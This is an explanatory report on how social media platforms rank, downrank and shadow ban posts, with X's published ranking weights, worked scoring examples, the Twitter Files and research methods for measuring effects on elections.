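# Algorithmic ranking, shadow banning and visibility filtering: their measured effects on elections and public discourse

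## What are ranking, downranking and shadow banning?

Social media platforms hold far more posts than any user could read, so they must choose which to show and in what order. Most large platforms now use ranking, in which software scores the items it could show a particular user and orders them by score. Downranking lowers an item's score, so that it appears further down or not at all. Shadow banning is a looser and more contested term, usually for a loss of visibility that the platform does not disclose to the person affected. These choices matter in politics because feeds, search results and trending lists carry campaign messages, news and election rumours, and a handful of companies control how widely each spreads.

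A recommender system, which is also the term in EU law, finds, scores, filters and orders content for a user. It scores content mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions the platform can measure, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. In an algorithmic feed, the system chooses which posts appear and in what order, and often includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Order alone can determine whether anyone sees a post. Instagram users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure cited in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

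### One post, from promotion to removal

Suppose that in the week before a local election, Ana, who has 2,000 followers, posts a video complaining that her polling station has no wheelchair ramp. The platform could treat the video in any of these ways, from most generous to harshest.

| Treatment | What happens to Ana's video |
|---|---|
| Promotion | The system recommends it to people who do not follow her, because it predicts that they will watch |
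| Chronological display | Her followers come to it in its turn, after anything newer |
| Downranking | It stays in her followers' feeds with a lower score, beneath posts it would otherwise have beaten |
| Visibility filtering | A rule keeps it out of recommendations, search results or trending lists, though people can still find it on her profile |
| Hiding from everyone else | Ana sees her video as usual and nobody else does |
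| Removal | The platform deletes it |

Visibility reduction is the general name for measures between ordinary display and removal. "Visibility filtering" began as an internal name at Twitter (X since 2023) for the tools that limit where a post or account can appear. *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, the company's 2023 statement of its enforcement policy, used the term publicly. Shadow banning has no single place in the table because it depends on what the platform tells Ana. If the platform downranks her video without telling her, most people today would call that a shadow ban. A notice would let her know about the downranking and object to it.

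Gillespie (2022) points out in *Do Not Recommend*, an essay on limiting reach as a form of content moderation, that a post has no "normal" reach, because its spread depends on who happened to see it early, what else was on the platform and what news was breaking that day. A claim about amplification therefore has to name a baseline. In most research, amplification means how much more widely content spreads under a ranking system than under a stated alternative, usually a chronological feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* defines it more broadly, to include any feature that increases exposure beyond what basic hosting and transmission would give. Neither baseline is free of bias, since a chronological feed, for example, favors people who post often.

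### From followed accounts to recommended ones

In the 2000s, neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for resharing someone else's post, and a feed showed only posts written by the accounts a user followed. Resharing then let a post spread from one person's followers to another's, and a few posts went "viral". Twitter worked almost purely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016.

Platforms next began to limit the spread of posts that they disliked but did not want to delete. In May 2018, after two years of criticism over misinformation, Facebook announced that it would downrank misleading or sensational content that broke no rule. YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019 for videos that came close to breaking its rules, and gave as examples phony miracle cures and the claim that the earth is flat. Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok adopted comparable limits with less publicity.

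Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued in November 2018 that changing the rules to ban such posts would only move the problem, because people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever a company sets them. Gillespie doubts that people's tastes work this way. Drawing on background conversations with platform employees, he adds some less flattering motives for demoting posts instead of deleting them: demotion carries less political risk, outsiders have trouble spotting it, and the company can keep earning money from users who seek the material out.

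Meanwhile, feeds were showing more posts from accounts that users didn't follow. TikTok built its main screen, the "For You" page, around predicted interest, with little regard to whom a user follows, and its success pushed older platforms the same way. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told investors that all content first came from friends, family and followed accounts, and that a second era began when the company added material from creators. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), recommendations from sources the user had no connection to made up 39.0% of views in the US Facebook Feed in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second. The figure for the last quarter of 2021 was 10.7%, according to an earlier edition cited by The Cryptonomist, a news site. The comparison is rough because the share of views outside Meta's main categories also grew, from 2.5%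 to 13.8%, but the increase is clear. A large following therefore guarantees a politician or a newspaper less than it did, and a change in the ranking system can take away an audience they spent years building.

### Why people disagree about the word

The term "shadow banning" comes from web forums. The legal scholar Leerssen (2023) writes in *An end to shadow banning* that it meant a deceptive kind of suspension there. Users could keep posting and noticed nothing, but nobody else could see their posts (fifth row of the table).

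"Shadow banning" became a political term in July 2018, when Vice News reported that Twitter's search box was failing to suggest the accounts of prominent Republicans, including the party's chairwoman, Ronna McDaniel, but that Democrats were not affected. President Trump accused the company of shadow banning. In a statement carried by Fortune (2018), Twitter denied the practice and said it was fixing a fault that kept some accounts from appearing as automatic suggestions, though they still appeared in search results. Two executives, Kayvon Beykpour and Vijaya Gadde, repeated the denial in a blog post quoted in TheWrap's *Twitter Insists ‘We Do Not Shadow Ban’*. They defined shadow banning as deliberately making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge, but conceded that followers "may have to do more work" to find some tweets.

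Both sides could therefore be right by their own definitions. Leerssen objects that Twitter's denial left open whether it was downranking people without notice, which is what many of the accusers meant. The confusion continued after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. He gave selected journalists internal records in which executives discussed visibility filtering, and presented the records as proof of shadow banning. Fortune (2023) cited Twitter's old definition to object that limiting the visibility of posts was not shadow banning, but then used the term for Twitter's plan to suppress accounts that did not pay for a subscription. That plan fits the old definition poorly because Twitter had announced it.

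Users and researchers mostly use the term "shadow banning" more broadly. *Shadow banning*, a study of Latin American cases by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky for the media-policy group OBSERVACOM, includes smaller audiences for posts, absence from search results, suggestions and hashtags, hidden replies, and the loss of functions such as liking. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) defines it as limiting some users' visibility without their knowledge. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) treats the term as a synonym for reducing visibility and doesn't include secrecy in the definition. It also notes that X's terms of service began to acknowledge such practices in 2024.

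The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets transparency and risk duties for online platforms. Its preamble uses "shadow banning" in the older sense of blocking a user from an online community without the user being aware (Council of the European Union, 2022). The preamble counts demotion in ranking as a restriction of visibility but does not call it shadow banning. Leerssen thinks this matters little in practice, because the binding articles never use the phrase and cover demotion anyway.

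Shadow banning is most usefully defined as any reduction in visibility that the platform does not disclose to the affected user. This definition includes the secrecy that makes the practice hard to contest, and it excludes ordinary unpopularity, which users easily mistake for shadow banning. A 2022 study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that a TikTok account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one, so a run of poor results is weak evidence of shadow banning. Users also can't infer the size of a penalty from the size of a drop in reach. In a simulation for the same essay, a 10% cut in the chance that a user would see a post in their feed hardly changed its total reach, while a 20% cut reduced that reach tenfold because the post no longer spread beyond the author's immediate network.

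### Four claims that people run together

Anyone who says an algorithm swung an election is making four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system changed what people saw, that it did so unequally, that this changed opinions, and that it changed votes.

To show that ranking or filtering changed what people saw, a researcher needs a record of what appeared on their screens and a fair estimate of what would have appeared otherwise, but doesn't need to survey their opinions. A platform's own logs are the best record, though donated browsing data and test accounts can be used instead.

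Measuring unequal exposure also requires comparing the two sides. If one party's posts get twice as many views as its rival's, the party may simply have more followers, post more often or make better videos. Researchers therefore have to compare each side with its own baseline, or match accounts with similar followings and activity. Any gap that remains does not show that the company intended it, because a formula that treats every post alike can still favour the side whose posts get more clicks. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as internal documents, code or testimony.

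Measuring a feed's effect on opinions requires studying people, normally with surveys, and a suitable comparison group is essential. Users who choose a chronological feed may already be more interested in politics, so comparing them with users who kept the algorithmic feed would confuse the effect of the feed with existing differences between the two groups.

Effects on votes are even harder to measure. In the United States, researchers can test effects on turnout directly because public records show whether a registered voter took part in an election. But the ballot is secret, so evidence on vote choice comes from what people report or from results for whole districts. The overall effect on an election also tends to be small. Suppose a ranking change reaches a fifth of the electorate and persuades one in every 200 of those voters to switch candidates. One voter in 1,000 then switches, which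 moves the gap between the two candidates by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but it wouldn't change the winner in most races.

### The researchers' vocabulary

Suppose 2,000 volunteers join a study before an election. In random assignment, a computer picks 1,000 of them at random to get a chronological feed, and the rest keep the algorithmic one. Because only chance determined the groups, they should be alike in age, politics and habits, apart from small differences. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, that suggests the feed caused the difference.

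Some volunteers will not keep the feed they are assigned. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the chronological group switch back after a day. Dropping them from the analysis would be a mistake, because they probably differ from the people who stayed. Researchers usually compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including those who switched, and call the difference the intention-to-treat effect. If 62% of the chronological group vote and 60% of the other group do, the effect is 2 percentage points, which is an increase of about 3.3% over the other group's rate. If the feed did nothing to the 300 who left, its effect on the 700 who stayed was about 2.9 points, or 2 divided by 0.7. Intention-to-treat figures can therefore understate the effect of using a feed for the whole study.

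The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from roughly −2.3 to +6.3 points. Such an interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. This one includes zero, so the feed may have had no effect. But the study has not shown that it had none, because the interval also includes effects as large as 6 points. With 50,000 people in each group, the interval around the same difference would be about 1.4 to 2.6 points.

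Attitudes are rarely measured with yes-or-no answers, so researchers often report effects on them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Someone who rates their own party at 75 out of 100 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50. If the standard deviation of these gaps is 25 and a new feed narrows the average gap by 2, the effect is 2 divided by 25, or 0.08 standard deviations. This is not the same as 8% or 8 percentage points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

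A sock-puppet audit uses artificial accounts instead of volunteers. Researchers might, for example, have twenty accounts follow only left-wing politicians and another twenty follow only right-wing ones, then record what the platform shows each account. Unlike real users, the accounts can be identical in every other respect. Because they have no opinions and don't vote, the audit can test only claims about exposure. Its findings apply to real users only to the extent that the accounts scroll and click as real users do.

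## How does a platform decide the order of a feed?

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so its "For You" feed is the best-documented example of ranking. The company first released code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that the feed used the same kind of system as most large platforms. The system gathers a pool of posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, and combines the predictions into a score. It then adjusts the order using further rules and inserts advertisements last.

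### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

Twitter's users posted about 500 million tweets a day in 2023, far too many to score for each person. When someone opened the feed, the system first picked about 1,500 candidates, as Twitter explained when it released the code. Some came from accounts the user followed, with more from those the user seemed likely to interact with. To find posts by strangers, the system looked at what accounts the user followed, and people with similar interests, had engaged with. It also sorted users into about 145,000 communities, from small groups of friends to huge audiences for news or pop culture, and looked for posts that were popular in the communities closest to the user's interests. On average, half of the finished feed came from strangers.

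A post that isn't selected as a candidate in this first step cannot appear, however high it would have scored. The selection of candidates therefore affects who gets an audience, although public arguments about "the algorithm" are mostly about the later steps.

For each candidate, a neural network then estimated the chance that the user would take each of ten actions, such as liking the tweet or replying to it. The network had about 48 million parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit past behaviour. It used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the tweet. It learned patterns, such as football fans liking tweets about football, from records of how people had reacted to earlier tweets, not from rules written by Twitter's staff.

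### Turning predictions into a score

The system combines the predictions with a simple formula:

**score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)**

The sign Σ means that the products for all the actions are added together. The model estimates the probabilities, which differ for every pairing of user and post, and the company sets the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes forecasting a reaction from the platform's judgement about how much that reaction should count.

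Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights Twitter used in 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A report had −369, and milder negative feedback, such as marking a tweet as uninteresting, had −74.

Suppose Ben's town is arguing about closing a street to cars, and two posts are candidates for his feed. One thanks the volunteers who ran last week's street party. The other says anyone who supports the closure despises working people. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out the less important actions.

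| Action | 2023 weight | Agreeable post: chance | Adds to score | Provocative post: chance | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
| **Score** | | | **0.218** | | **0.491** |

The provocative post wins with more than twice the score, even though Ben is less than a third as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. Replies account for its whole advantage, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. The penalty for reports limits this advantage. If the predicted chance of a report were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the provocative post would score only 0.122 and lose. The example shows that such a formula can favour provocation. The audits discussed later examine whether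 real feeds do so.

People often misread these weights. Engadget, for example, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but under the published weights it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. The weights apply to the chance that Ben will reply, not to the number of replies a post has already received, so a post with thousands of replies could still score badly for him.

Changing the weights may also matter less than it seems. Because the formula adds up different kinds of predicted engagement, a post can make up for few predicted replies with many predicted likes and retweets. Li and Gao built a simulation of the 2023 algorithm and calibrated it with tweets about the 2024 US election. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility sites. Changing the weights did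 little to close the gap in exposure between the two kinds of tweet, and sometimes widened it. A rule that held posts back unless they were predicted to get enough replies and quotes did more to close it.

However, Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, so Ben's furious reply would count as much as a considered one. Their result also depends on how closely simulated users behave like real ones. It is better evidence that the form of the equation matters than that this fix would work on X.

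### Adjusting the order

Several rules change posts' scores or the order those scores produce. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a paying subscriber's reply through the version of the code that X released in 2025, using the feed of someone who did not follow that subscriber. The system would drop the reply before scoring if it was more than 48 hours old or if the viewer had already seen it. After scoring, the default settings multiplied its score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the subscriber and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left 56.25% of the original score. Optional filters could then remove the reply if Grok, X's large language model, had labelled it as spam, violence, gore or adult content.

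Other rules add variety. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes one that stops any one author from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. A politician who posts eight times in a morning can therefore have seven of those posts ranked at reduced scores. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place.

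The system adds advertisements in the last step, but they can also affect the order of ordinary posts. The August 2026 code identifies which posts are suitable for advertisers to appear beside, and it can reorder the feed to place those posts next to advertisements. In that version the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The extra posts replace any that fail a final check on whether they may appear.

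### What Facebook and TikTok chose to count

Facebook had also chosen to favor conversation, five years before Twitter published its weights. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would put more emphasis on "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents that listed the points for each type of interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people interacting were connected.

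Facebook gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like, close to Twitter's ratio of 27 to 1 for a reply. Both companies had good reason to do this, since writing a comment takes more effort than tapping a button and may be better evidence of a person's interest. But people also make that effort when they are angry, and Facebook gave the angry face the same five points as the heart.

TikTok's ranking depends more on what people watch. The company told users in 2020 that finishing a longer video was a strong sign of interest. In 2021 the New York Times described an internal document containing a simplified formula, also a weighted sum, with terms for likes, comments, playing a video and time spent playing it. Watching gives TikTok information about every viewer, including the majority who never comment on a video, because everyone who sees one either keeps watching or swipes away.

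User behaviour also determines which videos become candidates. *X-Rec Technical Report (2026)*, which is by TikTok engineers and unrelated to the platform X, describes a new way to find them. A model uses the sequence of items a user has interacted with to generate several points on a mathematical map of videos, and the system retrieves videos near those points. This is meant to cover the user's separate interests instead of a compromise between them. When TikTok introduced the method for one category of content, engagement with that category rose by about 4.1% and overall engagement by about 0.01%.

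Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out viewing time, which Narayanan welcomed because people will stare at trashy content they would never share. X now includes viewing time. In the August 2026 weights, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

### X's switch to a Grok-based recommender

The 2023 weights are out of date. X published code for a new system on 20 January 2026, ten days after Musk promised it, and he said updates would follow every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). Social Media Today reported that Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since the previous November. Six days after the release, the European Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems.

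The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted its design from Grok-1, an earlier xAI language model. It estimates how likely a user is to take each action, rather than writing text. Engineers previously chose thousands of facts to feed into the ranking network, but the new model works mainly from the history of what a user has liked, replied to and shared. X says in its description of the code, copied by HackerNoon, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

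X's 2023 system ranked posts by predicting what a user would do, and so does the new one, which uses Grok. As Li and Gao point out, X replaced the model that makes the predictions and kept the weighted sum that turns them into a score. A researcher overstated the change in telling Engadget that the old system had ranked posts by actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one used Grok's predictions.

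In January X withheld the new weights "for security reasons". It published them on 13 August, in a release that also covered its filters and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5 and the weight of a report has changed from −369 to −234. Copying a post's link, presumably to send it to someone, has the largest positive weight among the main actions, at 20.

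With the new numbers, and a weight of 1 for a retweet as before, the agreeable post scores higher for Ben than the provocative one, 0.147 to 0.116. But X also adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is not itself a reply or a repost. If Ben and both authors followed each other, the provocative post would again score higher, 1.016 to 0.297. These sums leave out most of the sixty predictions, but they show that changing a few settings can reverse the order without any change to the model.

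People at X still make many of the ranking decisions. The transformer now produces the predictions, but staff chose the weights, the bonus, the 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and the limits on accounts that post often.

The August release also led to a false claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that came from dividing 234 by 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the predicted probability of a report and does not subtract anything for each report a post receives. Reports are so rare that this probability needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. Organized mass reporting might still hurt a post in other ways, for example by drawing moderators' attention or changing the data on which X trains its models.

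### Boosts for particular accounts

A platform can also multiply the scores of posts from chosen accounts. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid service, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. If Ben's agreeable post had come from a Blue subscriber and the provocative post had not, the agreeable post's 2023 score would have risen from 0.218 to 0.872 for a follower, enough to beat the provocative post. For a non-follower it would have risen to 0.436, still too low.

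How many views a fourfold score adds depends on where the post would otherwise have ranked. A post that was already going to be first gains nothing, while one just below the cutoff might go from no views to thousands and then spread further through reposts. Narayanan therefore warns that the boost to a subscriber's reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, and that only Twitter could measure it.

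Bekavac and Mayer found that these explicit boosts had either disappeared from the 2025 code or remained only in parts that no longer ran. Subscriber status was still an input to the ranking model, though, so it could raise or lower a score by an amount that outsiders could not see, which would make any favouritism harder to detect than a visible multiplier.

The best-known allegation is that Twitter boosted Musk's own tweets. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry because a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. According to its sources inside the company, engineers then made the system multiply the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Musk said reports that his tweets had received unusual promotion were false. Many users had noticed his tweets filling their feeds that week, which is consistent with the report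 but doesn't establish how large any boost was or how it worked.

The code released six weeks later, at the end of March, contained the label "author_is_elon" beside labels for Republican and Democratic authors. Comments in the code described them as "used purely for metrics collection", according to Fortune, and Musk said that he had not known about them. A label used only to track how an account is doing does not boost that account. The released code also could not show what the company had been running in mid-February.

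In the 2025 code, Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it in the release. They could not rule out its use in systems that X had not published.

### What published code leaves out

Code shows which actions a system can consider and how it could use them. It rarely explains why a particular person saw a particular post, because that depends on a trained model and the user's own data. Narayanan argues that platforms generally cannot publish the model or the data without violating users' privacy. He also considers the training data much more important than the code, because two algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

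The 2025 release also left out the live settings. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. Those values could also differ between groups of users, because platforms constantly run experiments. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depended on something missing from the release, including both ranking models, the instructions given to Grok for labelling posts, and a list of "evergreen" posts that qualified for extra routes into the feed. A company could make manual exceptions in these outside lists and settings, and a reader of the code would see only that the system consulted them.

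Published code can also include parts that the platform no longer uses. X's 2025 release contained unused parts of the 2023 system, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who found those filters without checking whether they still ran could wrongly accuse X of suppressing its rivals.

X has since filled some of these gaps. In May 2026 it added a version of the full ranking process that outsiders could run, and in August it released the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people could now run the ranker and the scoring system themselves. Researchers can therefore test how changing a weight would reorder a set of posts, which was impossible with the January code. They still cannot tell from the release whether X's servers use the same code and weights. In July Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review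 and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the system in use, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). To answer the questions that the published code leaves open, those reviewers would need to see the live settings, the current experiments and any lists of accounts that receive special treatment.

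## How do platforms limit a post's reach without removing it?

A platform can lower a post's score, keep the post out of recommendations or search, hide it among replies, or turn off the buttons that spread it. X uses all of these against posts that break its rules. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, it may exclude such a post from search results and trends, remove it from the For You and Following feeds, or show it only on the author's profile. "Limited visibility" can therefore mean anything from a slightly lower place in a feed to near disappearance.

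### Score penalties

Most score penalties begin with a classifier, software that estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category such as spam, abuse or clickbait. If the likelihood is high enough, the ranking system multiplies the post's score by a number below one. The author may not notice, because the post stays on their profile and still reaches some followers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code X released in 2025 could attach 13 Grok labels and scores to each post, including a "low quality" label and a "slop" score. The code didn't define either term or show whether X had switched the labels on.

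When the content a classifier is built to detect is rare, a large share of the posts it flags can be legitimate. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are spam, and a classifier flags 95% of the spam and 2% of the legitimate posts. It flags 9,500 spam posts and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of the flagged posts are legitimate. Deleting every flagged post would be reckless, which is one reason to prefer a milder penalty.

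The effect of a mild penalty can grow as a post spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's video about the polling station first reaches 1,000 people. A tenth of viewers like or share it, and each reaction leads the system to show it to 12 more people, so the second round reaches 1,200. If a classifier halves the video's score, and this halves its views at every step, the video first reaches 500 people and each reaction brings 6 more, so the second round reaches 300.

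| Round | Views, normal score | Reactions | Views, halved score | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 120 | 300 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 144 | 180 | 18 |
| 4 | 1,728 | 173 | 108 | 11 |
| 5 | 2,074 | 207 | 65 | 6 |
| **Total** | **7,442** | | **1,153** | |

Halving the score reduces the video's views by about 85%. At the normal score, each round's audience is 1.2 times as large as the one before, but at the halved score it is only 0.6 times as large, so the video stops spreading. Any cut of more than about 17% would make the audience shrink each round. This threshold probably explains the result of the simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where a 20% cut had a far larger effect than a 10% cut.

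If the platform lifted the penalty after the first round, the video would grow again from its 500 viewers but finish with 3,721 views, half its normal total. Real feeds are less regular, but early reactions do matter in them. For example, X's 2025 code looked up one measure of how well a post matched a viewer's interests only if the post had at least nine likes.

### Recommendations, search, replies and sharing

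A filter on recommendations leaves a post in followers' feeds but stops the platform from suggesting it to anyone else. In 2019 Instagram began to keep some sexually suggestive posts out of its Explore page and hashtag pages even though they broke no rule. This kind of filter reduces an author's audience far more on TikTok, where most viewing happens on the For You page. TikTok's community guidelines list material that may stay on the platform but is not eligible for that page, such as videos by users under 16 and unverified claims about an ongoing emergency. Since 2024 TikTok has also penalized people who repeatedly post ineligible videos. It can temporarily exclude their whole account from recommendations and make it harder to find in search. The company said it would notify these users and let them appeal.

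Platforms can exclude posts from search based on the account instead of the post. Bekavac and Mayer found a search filter in X's code that uses a minimum reputation score. The score runs from 0 to 100, depends on who follows the account, and falls if the account follows many more people than follow it. A user who fell below the minimum could easily miss this unless they searched for their own posts from another account. The 2018 fault in Twitter's search suggestions was milder because the affected accounts still appeared in search results.

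X collapses replies that it considers potentially abusive or low in quality, so readers have to choose to open them. According to X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*, X may also limit the reach of someone's posts if they post to a number of accounts and those accounts block or mute them, because X treats this as a sign that people don't want to see their posts. The page also says that experiments may limit the reach of some posts. It contains no promise to tell the people affected in either case.

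Limits on sharing are much easier to notice. When a post breaks X's rules but X thinks the public should still be able to see it, X puts the post behind a notice. The company, then called Twitter, did this in May 2020 to a post by President Trump about the protests in Minneapolis, and disabled likes, replies and ordinary retweets. Advertisers also know when a platform refuses to sell them reach. TikTok has banned political advertising since 2019, so a candidate there cannot buy ads to make up for a poor ranking score.

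### What the Twitter Files showed

In December 2022 the journalist Bari Weiss, whom Musk had given access to Twitter's records, published screenshots of a tool that staff used to manage accounts. The account of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, had the tag "Trends Blacklist". Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator, had the tag "Search Blacklist", and Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, had "Do Not Amplify". Weiss also reported that a small group of senior executives decided the most sensitive cases. Staff had to consult that group before acting against Libs of TikTok, a right-wing account that was also on the trends blacklist.

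The screenshots are good evidence that Twitter limited whole accounts as well as single posts, and that some of these decisions involved people. They also contradict Fortune's statement in September 2023 that X was about to limit entire accounts for the first time. Twitter acknowledged in April 2023 that it, like other platforms, had "not historically been transparent" about restricting the reach of posts.

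The records did not establish political bias. To do that, researchers would need a full list of the tagged accounts, or a random sample, so they could compare left-wing and right-wing accounts that had behaved similarly. Weiss published only a handful of examples, most of them conservative. That imbalance could reflect political targeting, more rule-breaking among those accounts, or the choice of examples. The screenshots also didn't show how much each tag reduced an account's views, so they cannot support any claim about votes.

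It is still unclear why accounts received these tags, even after the code was published. Both the 2023 and 2025 releases include a post label called "DoNotAmplify" and rules for dropping posts that carry it, but Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in either release that shows what triggers the label.

### X's labels and its restriction checker

Musk announced in November 2022 that Twitter's new policy was "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". In April 2023, the company said it would keep limiting the reach of posts that broke its rules but would start labeling them publicly. The first labels read "Visibility limited: this tweet may violate Twitter's rules against hateful conduct", as Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* reported. They applied only to individual posts and, at first, only to hateful conduct. An author who disagreed could send feedback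 but not appeal, according to Engadget's *Twitter will label tweets limited due to hate policy violations*. X now accepts appeals against these labels.

The policy covered posts that the company believed had broken a rule. It did little to help users whose posts a spam filter had caught or whose accounts had poor reputation scores. Musk had promised more around the time of the Twitter Files, when he wrote that an update would show users whether they had been shadow banned, why, and how to appeal.

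X released a tool of this kind, "Under the Hood", on 13 August 2026, more than three and a half years later. According to Social Media Today, it was first available to a random group of users whose accounts were at least a year old and who had posted at least ten times in the previous month. The tool produces a monthly report that lists the labels on a user's account and posts and briefly describes what each label does.

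Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) includes a developer's July report for his own account. X had labelled 2 of his 383 posts, or 0.52%, as possible spam and excluded them from recommendations to people who did not follow him. The label's name, "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL", suggests a classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if it flags more innocent posts. The report did not identify the two posts, so he could not judge whether X had made a mistake.

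X has expanded the tool twice since then. In September it added information about limits required by local law, including the country where X has withheld a post, according to Hutchinson's *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026). On 30 October it began to identify the individual posts that had received a label, but only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts that month had received that label, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

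Under that condition, the people who most need the detail don't get it. A user with 383 posts can see which ones were affected if there are 19, but not if there are 20. Anyone who posted 20 times or fewer that month, such as an ordinary user who posts every other day, can never see which posts were affected, because even one is at least 5% of the total. X may have chosen the limit to stop spammers from working out what its filters catch.

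The checker's report covers labels, but X can demote some replies without labelling them. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the August code, examines replies in conversations where either the original author or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. A Grok model scores each reply from 0 to 3, and a zero normally brings a label. For government accounts and others with a high reputation, the code skips the label but still records the zero for ranking. The blogger had not seen a report from the checker, so the absence of these demotions from it is an inference, and only X knows how often they happen. X also left the written instructions for its spam classifier out of the release, to make the system harder to game.

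The checker is still an improvement on 2022, when the platform didn't tell users about these limits. A user can now learn that X applied a particular limit, which is far better evidence than a drop in views. They can't learn how many views they lost because of it, and a report showing no limits doesn't mean that the ranking model scored their posts well.

### Meta's demotions and its limits on politics

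In September 2021 Facebook published its Content Distribution Guidelines, which list the kinds of post it demotes. They include clickbait, links to pages stuffed with advertisements, exaggerated health claims, posts that fact-checkers have rated false, and posts that probably break a rule although nobody has confirmed it. The list lets people argue about the policy, but users can't learn from it how large a penalty is or whether a classifier has put their own post into one of the categories.

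Meta also limited posts because of their subject. In February 2021, Facebook began testing a feed with less political content on a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. It said users had complained of too much politics, although political posts made up only about 6% of what Americans saw. In August, the company said part of its method was to give less weight to the chance that a user would comment on or share a political post. The same change to Twitter's 2023 formula would have reversed the order of Ben's two posts, since the provocative one ranked higher only because of its predicted replies.

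Facebook later extended the changes worldwide. In February 2024 Meta announced that Instagram and Threads, its text-based network, would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user chose to receive them. Professional accounts on Instagram could check whether their recent political posts had made them ineligible for recommendation. Because Meta disclosed the limit, it was not a shadow ban in the strict sense, but most people who had never opened the settings probably did not know about it.

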